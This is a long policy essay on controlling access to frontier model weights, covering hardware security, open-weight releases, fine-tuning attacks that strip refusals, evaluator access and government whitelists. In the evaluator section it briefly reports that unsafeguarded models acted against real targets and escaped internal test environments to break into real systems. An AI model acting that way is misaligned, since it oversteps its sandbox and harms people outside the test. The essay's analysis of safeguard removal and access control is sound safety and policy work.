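A stricter option is an air gap, in which the computers holding the weights have no connection to outside networks. In a May 2026 entry in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, largely to measure how much the security slowed people down. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype lacked equally strong physical security, and Anthropic has since added the physical security of its data centres to its goals because it is building more data centres.

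Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. This could expose a thief smuggling out pieces of the weights disguised as ordinary answers. But Anthropic warns in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### On other people's computers

In many arrangements, the weights sit on someone else's machine, but the lab hasn't clearly given them away. If the machine's owner could break the agreement and copy or change the model without the lab's help, the lab has in effect handed over the weights, whatever the terms of the contract.

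Leading labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which also sell access to the labs' models. Amazon sells this access through a service called Bedrock. It has said that it runs the models in accounts the labs can't enter, and that the labs can't see customers' prompts. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock can only prompt the model. Amazon has custody of the machines that hold the weights, although Anthropic never meant Amazon to use the weights for its own purposes.

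A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its cloud provider. Anthropic had committed to resist corporate spies, which in the post's view should include spies working for the cloud companies, since these have their own AI products. Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip must decrypt the weights to run the model, and people with unlimited access to the chip have many ways to attack it. According to the post, an Anthropic security executive replied that the company had already excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it plans for. The post takes these insiders to include executives at cloud companies.

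That settles what Anthropic has promised, but it doesn't make the weights any safer. But the cloud companies have strong reasons not to steal them. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would frighten the others. A dishonest technician with a grievance is probably a more realistic danger than an order from executives.

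Sealed hardware is meant to let a customer keep the machine without being able to read the weights. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in a customer's own building, with no internet connection if the customer prefers. Such systems can use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts whatever it keeps in memory. The lab supplies encrypted weights. When the machine starts, the processor produces a signed statement of which software is running. The lab's key system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if nobody has altered the software.

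If the seal holds, the customer owns the machine but has only prompting access, so it can't copy or retrain the model. The lab can't read the customer's prompts, but it can still withdraw the model if it designs the key to expire, say after 30 days, and refuses to issue another. At a site without an internet connection, someone would have to bring each new key by hand.

Sealed hardware is weakest against the people it has to keep out, because they have the machine and plenty of time. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to certify that software is protected, and showed that an attacker could use these keys to make unprotected AI software appear protected. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a foreign intelligence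 agency might. Sealed hardware is therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement with a mostly honest customer than to keeping weights from a determined one.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Researchers there and at two other national laboratories would be able to use the model. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI said that some of its researchers had security clearances and would advise on safety, and that the partners would carefully review how scientists used the model.

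OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the laboratory's staff can copy or retrain the model, so it isn't clear whether they hold the weights in the full sense. Either way, OpenAI can't monitor a classified network from its offices or send it a new filter overnight, so it has to rely on people where it would normally use software. But armed guards, background checks and a network cut off from the internet probably protect the weights from theft better than most companies could.

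### When the customer fears the lab

A lab sees its power to filter, update or withdraw a model as a safeguard, but a customer may see it as a weakness because it lets another organisation change or stop a system the customer depends on.

This was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

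The designation remains contested. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Giving the Pentagon the weights would remove part of the risk that the government described. Anthropic couldn't switch off a copy on the military's own machines, and that copy would change only when the military installed an update. But Anthropic would still have influenced the model through training. The military could fine-tune away refusals that it found in testing, but it would have much more trouble finding a behaviour that appeared only in rare circumstances, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights. To rule out such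 a behaviour, the military would need to know how Anthropic had trained the model, or train one itself.

If the military had the weights, Anthropic would lose its only practical means of enforcing the two limits it had asked for. It could no longer try to detect surveillance work and refuse to continue, as it could while hosting the model. It would have to rely on a contract, and would learn of a breach only if someone were willing to reveal classified work.

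Other customers have similar reasons to want the weights. A European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for almost three weeks during the June 2026 suspension, but could have kept using it if the hospital had the weights on its own computers.

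## Publishing the weights

Several companies have published the weights of strong models online, so a hospital that wants a model no one else can switch off can download one and run it on its own computers without negotiating with a lab. A developer that publishes open weights decides when to release them and what the model has learned by then, but not who uses it or for what.

### Why publication ends selection

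Unlike a lab that gives its weights to ten partners, a lab that publishes them doesn't know who has them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and users could no longer use the faulty one. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected file, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it.

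People who download a model can switch off its filters and, like fine-tuning customers, train away its refusals. They can also upload the result, so that the next person needs no skill. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published language models are versions tuned to disable the safeguards, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that a safety test of the original model reveals little about these altered versions, which nobody has to test before use.

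Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would need at least 35 H100 chips, which cost about $70 an hour to rent at $2 each. Most people use such a model through a company that hosts it, and that company can filter requests or stop offering the model. These limits keep out casual users but do much less against a criminal group that can afford $70 an hour.

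### Weights without the recipe

A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight models, and OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of the data that the standard definition of open source requires.

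Someone who has only the weights can use and alter the model but can't see what it learned from. That makes it harder to check whether a developer removed dangerous text from the training data, or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour during training. A full release allows those checks, but it also reveals training details that help others build the next model. Most fully open models so far have been much smaller than Kimi K3, so they have been of little use to attackers, though they have helped researchers a great deal.

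### What people gain from open weights

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Customers of a closed model rarely get the access needed to study its activations or how fine-tuning changes its behaviour. Researchers could not have run most of the experiments on fine-tuning and distillation defences described earlier without published models.

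Open weights also let people adapt a model without asking permission. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

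Users who download a model can keep private data on their own machines, and no company can take the model away from them. This matters more as hospitals and governments come to depend on a few companies, most of them American.

Developers also benefit from publishing the weights. Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access to Kimi K3 even while other companies host it, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American.

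Some of these benefits don't require a leading model. The cassava app runs on a phone, so a lab could withhold its most powerful weights without affecting the app. Safety research on the newest abilities and independence from the big providers require strong models, so restrictions would reduce these benefits more.

### Taking dangerous text out of the training data

The developer loses control of a model once its weights are published, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights already. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that someone who removes the model's refusals can still get little dangerous information from it.

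O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others. To build the filter, they used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple search then kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of all documents. A small classifier determined which of the rest to drop. It used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged, which also removed many harmless documents.

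The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated ones. They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after the main training.

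That is a large improvement on earlier defences, but the attack was cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the longest attack needed about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. Under the same assumptions as before, that is under nine hours on one H100 chip, or about $17. The attacker's real expense would be finding 300 million tokens of suitable text, and someone who had managed that could probably afford to train for longer.

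Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous material that someone put in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who has the right papers but understands little of them might get considerable help from a model that was never trained on them.

Filtering out only part of the text on a hazardous subject may achieve very little, because a model can still learn the subject from what remains. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology.

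### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to make the weights hard to retrain. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful text produces scrambled activations, while harmless text produces the same activations as before. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the activations in ways that would normally cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

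These methods make a model harder to trick with prompts, but O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently been enough to undo existing ones. Circuit breaking complemented their filter by offering some protection when the dangerous information was in the prompt, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

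### Testing the worst version first

A developer that tests only the version of a model it plans to publish will underestimate the danger if attackers will alter the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues built the most dangerous versions of it they could. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch.

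The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to research questions with a web browser. They used expert material and a set of laboratory protocols in which the model had to find mistakes that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions.

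The biology version improved a lot but still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that neither the biology version nor the hacking version reached the High level, and that on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI then published.

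This is a much better test than counting refusals. If anything, it put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open-weight models the same dangerous training. Its main weakness is that it measured only what people could do with the model in August 2025. The weights will still be available when someone invents a better training method or connects them to better tools, and OpenAI can't withdraw them if a later test finds the model dangerous.

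### Licences and waiting periods

Developers publish weights under licences that vary a lot. DeepSeek's allows almost any use. Others ban certain uses or require large businesses to pay. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products to display the Kimi name. TechInformed reports that these conditions don't apply to internal use, meaning use that doesn't make the model or its outputs available to others.

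A licence like this protects Moonshot's income and isn't meant to stop hackers. Even bans on harmful use are hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what people do on their own machines. Lambert adds that many of these terms are untested in court and that branding requirements have mostly not worked.

A short wait before publication can be more useful. Moonshot and Z.ai have both offered new models through their own services before publishing the weights, and Z.ai cited cybersecurity risk as its reason for delaying GLM-5.3's, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During the wait, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Both companies waited only about two weeks, which is long enough to catch an obvious problem but not to repair much software.

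### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. It had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

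Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the published version and 33% for the previous model, K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the model's gain over K3.

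Biology was an easier case for data filtering because a model can be good at almost everything its users want without knowing how viruses become more infectious. With software, a model that understands how programs work and fail has most of what it needs to attack them. Casper and colleagues had listed this overlap between useful and harmful knowledge as an unsolved problem for filtering. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers have made, although the result is discouraging.

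The 81% also needs some caution because it comes from Moonshot's own test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, gave K3 a similar task with 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but on this harder target it never took full control. The most capable models did so with 20 of the flaws on average.

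AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks with stronger defences than the networks it used before. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three of these networks and that neither completed the hardest. About five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

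### What a model adds to the danger

The argument for withholding weights has three premises: that the model gives people dangerous abilities they can't already get, that withholding the weights delays others, and that someone uses the delay well. If any premise is false, the lab gives up the benefits of openness for little or nothing.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim of added ability. They argued that analysts should assess marginal risk, the increase in danger over what existing technology already allows. Analysts should first identify a specific threat, estimate its size without open models and examine how well current defences handle it, and only then ask what an open model changes. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. They can write these emails without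 AI, and spam filters and browser warnings work in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on the misuse of open models had not made this kind of comparison.

The objection is strong for gpt-oss, which was similar to models people could already download. It is also consistent with the position of the US government's telecommunications agency, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act if the evidence changed.

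How much K3.1 Pro adds to what attackers can do depends on which model it is compared with. Moonshot says the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it doesn't extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. But for an attacker who wants to avoid those models' safeguards, the relevant comparison is with the best model already available for download. K3.1 Pro scored 48 percentage points higher than K3 on Moonshot's test. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 in the meantime, and it may have been better at hacking than K3. The gain over the best downloadable model could therefore be smaller than 48 points, though it is hard to believe that it was negligible.

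Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline also changes as new models are released. If ten releases each score five points higher than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, even though together they have raised the score by 50 points.

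A model can also add risk by being cheap, even if it can do nothing new. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. That difference would matter to someone scanning thousands of targets.

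### How long withholding delays others

The possible delay depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between each major open-weight model's release and that of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on a broad index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind |
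|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. In July AISI estimated four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Three to seven months is a reasonable range for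 most purposes, and distillation probably helps keep the lag from being longer.

How much of this delay a lab controls depends on how far its model is ahead of open-weight models. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison, everyone would immediately have a model that open-weight developers might need months to match. Anthropic preserves that gap by keeping the weights private. Moonshot could have caused much less delay by withholding the weights of K3.1 Pro, because people who wanted a model of that general ability could have downloaded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index that Raschka used, lists these two as the open-weight models with the highest intelligence scores. They may differ at hacking, but a developer with close competitors can't create much delay unless those competitors also withhold their weights.

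### What defenders do with the time

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, proposed treating this gap as an "adaptation buffer", the period between a leading lab reaching a dangerous ability and that ability becoming cheap and widespread. She argued that governments can't stop the spread permanently without increasingly intrusive controls, and should use the period to prepare. On this view, withholding weights is worthwhile to the extent that people use the extra time to prepare.

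Suppose a maker of hospital equipment gets access to a closed model that can find flaws in the equipment's software. The manufacturer needs one month to find the flaws and two to write and test the repairs, and hospitals take another four to install the updates, for a total of seven months. If an equally capable open-weight model is released after five months, attackers have two months to use it on hospitals that haven't updated. The lab with the closed model could remove this gap by giving the manufacturer access two months before anyone else. Developers of open-weight models could remove it by waiting two months, but only if all of them waited.

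Publishing a repair can help attackers until users receive it. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the updated browser reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such changes into working attacks on six releases. If a defender takes weeks to ship a finished repair, attackers can use the published changes to find the flaw in the meantime, and a long buffer won't make up for that delay.

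Withholding weights also holds back some defenders. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, many of which will never be invited into a programme like Glasswing. Their buffer begins only when they can use a capable model, whether through an affordable closed service or a download. A lab has a better case for keeping its weights private if it gives these teams access in some other way.

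Even a well-used buffer of five months is too short for some dangers. Nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus in that time. If a model could guide a novice through making such a virus, months of delay would help with smaller measures, such as better checks on orders for synthetic DNA. To do more, the leading lab and every developer that caught up with it would have to withhold their weights for years.

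## Choosing who gets access

A lab that keeps its weights private still has to decide who can use the model first. At the start of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made this decision themselves, but by July the US government was reportedly making part of it.

### From Glasswing to the White House list

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview. The members included 11 named outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers' models to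 catch up soon and wanted the people who maintain the software to find the flaws first. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations run or supply power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and that an attack on its code had to have the potential to be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

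Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it did not have safeguards strong enough to offer such a model to everyone, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new filters (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

In early June President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that labs take part voluntarily and that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have stronger powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the release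 of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed".

Two days after that article, the government stopped a release by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, though not in the way he had proposed. It used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since the rule would have excluded a Canadian water company while giving an American fraudster access.

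Many security experts thought the government had no good reason to act. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable 5 and found that the model posed no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 only for "a set of US organizations" that the government had approved, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, although many Glasswing members were foreign.

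OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. At the administration's request, OpenAI offered the model only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and didn't name them. ABC News reports that OpenAI had judged the model to be below its own risk threshold. The company accepted the arrangement but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

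*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that the government was choosing which companies could use the newest models. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that the labs had previously made this decision themselves, through Glasswing and through Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group for its cybersecurity model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change with a federal programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

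The official and the sources could both be right, because a government can leave the launch to the lab and still decide who gets the model early. *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*, a news report on the June order, describes a similar arrangement, with federal oversight of which "trusted partners" receive a model.

Companies that wanted to become trusted partners had trouble finding out how. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the things corporate America wants most, and reports that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company that failed to get a place would therefore have had little idea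 which requirement it had missed.

### The rules in December 2026

Anthropic has since replaced Glasswing's invitations with applications. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, and security teams now apply for the one that suits their work. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Life scientists have a separate programme.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no end date and lasts until the filters improve. It covers only new models, so the public can still use Fable 5.2. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's statement but confuses the pause with a separate six-week delay. Lotz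 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that this delay applies to the initial training of Anthropic's next model.

| Who | What Anthropic lets them use |
|---|---|
| Anyone who signs up | Fable 5.2, with its filters |
| Approved security teams | Mythos 5.2 and several other models, with fewer cyber filters depending on the tier |
| Approved life scientists | Mythos 5.2 and other advanced biological abilities |
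| Evaluators working inside the company | Access similar to an employee's |
| Anthropic's staff | Unreleased models as well, though the company has limited internal use of at least one |

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are no longer in force. The federal testing framework is voluntary, so a US lab can currently decline to have its model tested without breaking any federal requirement, though the government can apply pressure in other ways, as it showed in June. Amodei wants Congress to pass binding rules.

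### Why evaluators need deeper access

Deciding how much access to give outside evaluators is difficult. A security team can do useful work with prompting access, but an evaluator may need to see inside the model and switch off its safeguards to find out how dangerous it is. The evaluators best able to check a lab's claims are therefore also among the people who could do the most damage by leaking what they learned.

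The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires labs to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it more concrete. Each level combines a kind of access to the model with an amount of information about it.

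| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A small update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| 3 | White-box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

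Even black-box access can reveal a lot if the lab provides a version of the model without refusals or filters. Otherwise, an evaluator who asks about making a virus more infectious may learn only that the model won't answer.

Grey-box access makes measurements more precise. Suppose an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question 100 times and the model picks the dangerous answer 30 times. The estimate of 30% has a standard error of

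$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or nearly 5 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probability of each option can read the figure directly from one request.

White-box access lets an evaluator fine-tune the model to bring out a skill it has but doesn't show. It also gives the evaluator gradients, which show how small changes to the input or weights would alter the output. The evaluator can use gradients to search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

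Without this information, a test result can be hard to interpret. If a model does badly at planning laboratory work, the lab may have removed biology papers from its training data, or the evaluator may have written a poor test. The lab's own results could help show which explanation is right. With details of the safeguards, the evaluator would also know which weaknesses to look for.

The third part of the scheme is how long evaluators have access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues consider periods of more than 20 working days, which would let evaluators design new tests and repeat any that gave odd results, but a lab racing its competitors may not want to wait a month to release a model.

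### Keeping evaluators from leaking

The security risks are similar to those at every other level of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, one of the labs that would have to grant the access, helped pay for the research.

Three of the seven closely match the usual routes of spread. An evaluator could steal the weights, learn enough to help someone rebuild the model's abilities, or lose a login that an outsider then uses. The other four are tampering with the model, finding ways past its safeguards, exposing material by accident, and still having access after the job has finished, for example because nobody cancelled a key.

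Charnock and colleagues add that one evaluator may work for several labs and carry know-how between them without meaning to.

The main technical safeguard is to keep the weights on the lab's computers even for white-box work. The evaluator sends a request to fine-tune the model or show certain activations, and the lab's system runs it and returns the result. This is Shevlane's structured access with a wider set of permitted operations. The lab can also give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and log every file they open.

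The lab can let evaluators read sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Contracts can set out what evaluators may test and publish. More advanced methods would let an evaluator run tests without either side revealing its data to the other, but these are still slow for large models and awkward to operate.

Most of these measures protect the lab. People outside it also need protection from the tests, because evaluators often work with models whose safeguards are off. When the UK tested such models, they acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest and every key is secure. Johnson reports similar incidents at labs, where several companies' models escaped internal test environments during the summer and in some cases broke into real systems. Approval for a model without safeguards should therefore depend on how well the evaluator can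 contain it, as well as on who the evaluator is.

Anthropic has gone further than most proposals by giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have this access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation require something similar across the industry.

Anthropic still chooses who gets access. It left AISI out of the tests before the release of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, while giving access to similar American organisations. This was the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears that US developers were becoming protectionist. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but an evaluator has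 some reason to avoid annoying a lab that can leave it out of the next round.

### Can anyone tell who is trustworthy?

Sharing a dangerous model only with selected parties makes sense if four conditions hold. Whoever selects the parties must be able to identify trustworthy ones and must not abuse the power to choose. The selected parties' head start must protect other people as well, and those left out must lose less than the public gains.

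Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing covered how important an organisation's code was and how well it protected its systems. These criteria do little to predict what an individual employee will do, and a company that works with an organisation also relies on employees it didn't select. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April worked for vendors that Anthropic had hired for other work, and the person who leaked Mistral's model worked for one of its early customers.

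This risk grows with the number of members. If each organisation has a 2% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the same figure used to illustrate leaks of weights, the chance that at least one of 200 members does so in a given year is about 98%. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber abilities. Nobody could vet all of them as carefully as the first 50 partners.

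Whoever selects the members doesn't have to be right about everyone if they can detect misuse and stop it. This is much easier with prompting access than with weights, and it works reasonably well against cyberattacks, which usually take many requests. A lab could give a new member a narrow set of abilities at first and add more after months of normal use.

This works only if the lab can see the requests, but Anthropic lets some approved security customers use Mythos 5.2 without its 30-day data retention. It plans to give such customers automated monitoring that runs on data in their own systems.

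The reply is weaker for biology, where a single answer may be enough to do harm. A lab therefore has to be more confident about a biologist than about a programmer before granting access, and it will turn away more of the honest applicants.

### Whether the head start protects anyone else

Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for almost seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on simulated company networks. The organisations that joined in June had it for five months. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and the first one that anyone could download arrived in slightly less than six.

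By June the partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws. Many partners maintain software that other organisations depend on, so a repair to a browser or an operating system also protects people outside Glasswing. This is a strong argument for choosing members by how widely their code is used, because a few hundred organisations chosen this way can protect far more people than they employ.

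But the 10,000 figure counts flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Finding a flaw doesn't make it less dangerous until it is fixed, and a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to a thief. If partners can repair only 2,000 flaws in the time available, finding the other 8,000 early hasn't protected anyone yet.

The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have the least capacity to handle thousands of reported flaws. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security groups and is discussing how to expand the work of reviewing and repairing flaws. The donation is small compared with the $100 million of free use, most of which pays for finding flaws, though Anthropic says partners also use the model to write repairs. A better measure of Glasswing's success would be how many repairs users had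 installed before models like K3.1 Pro appeared.

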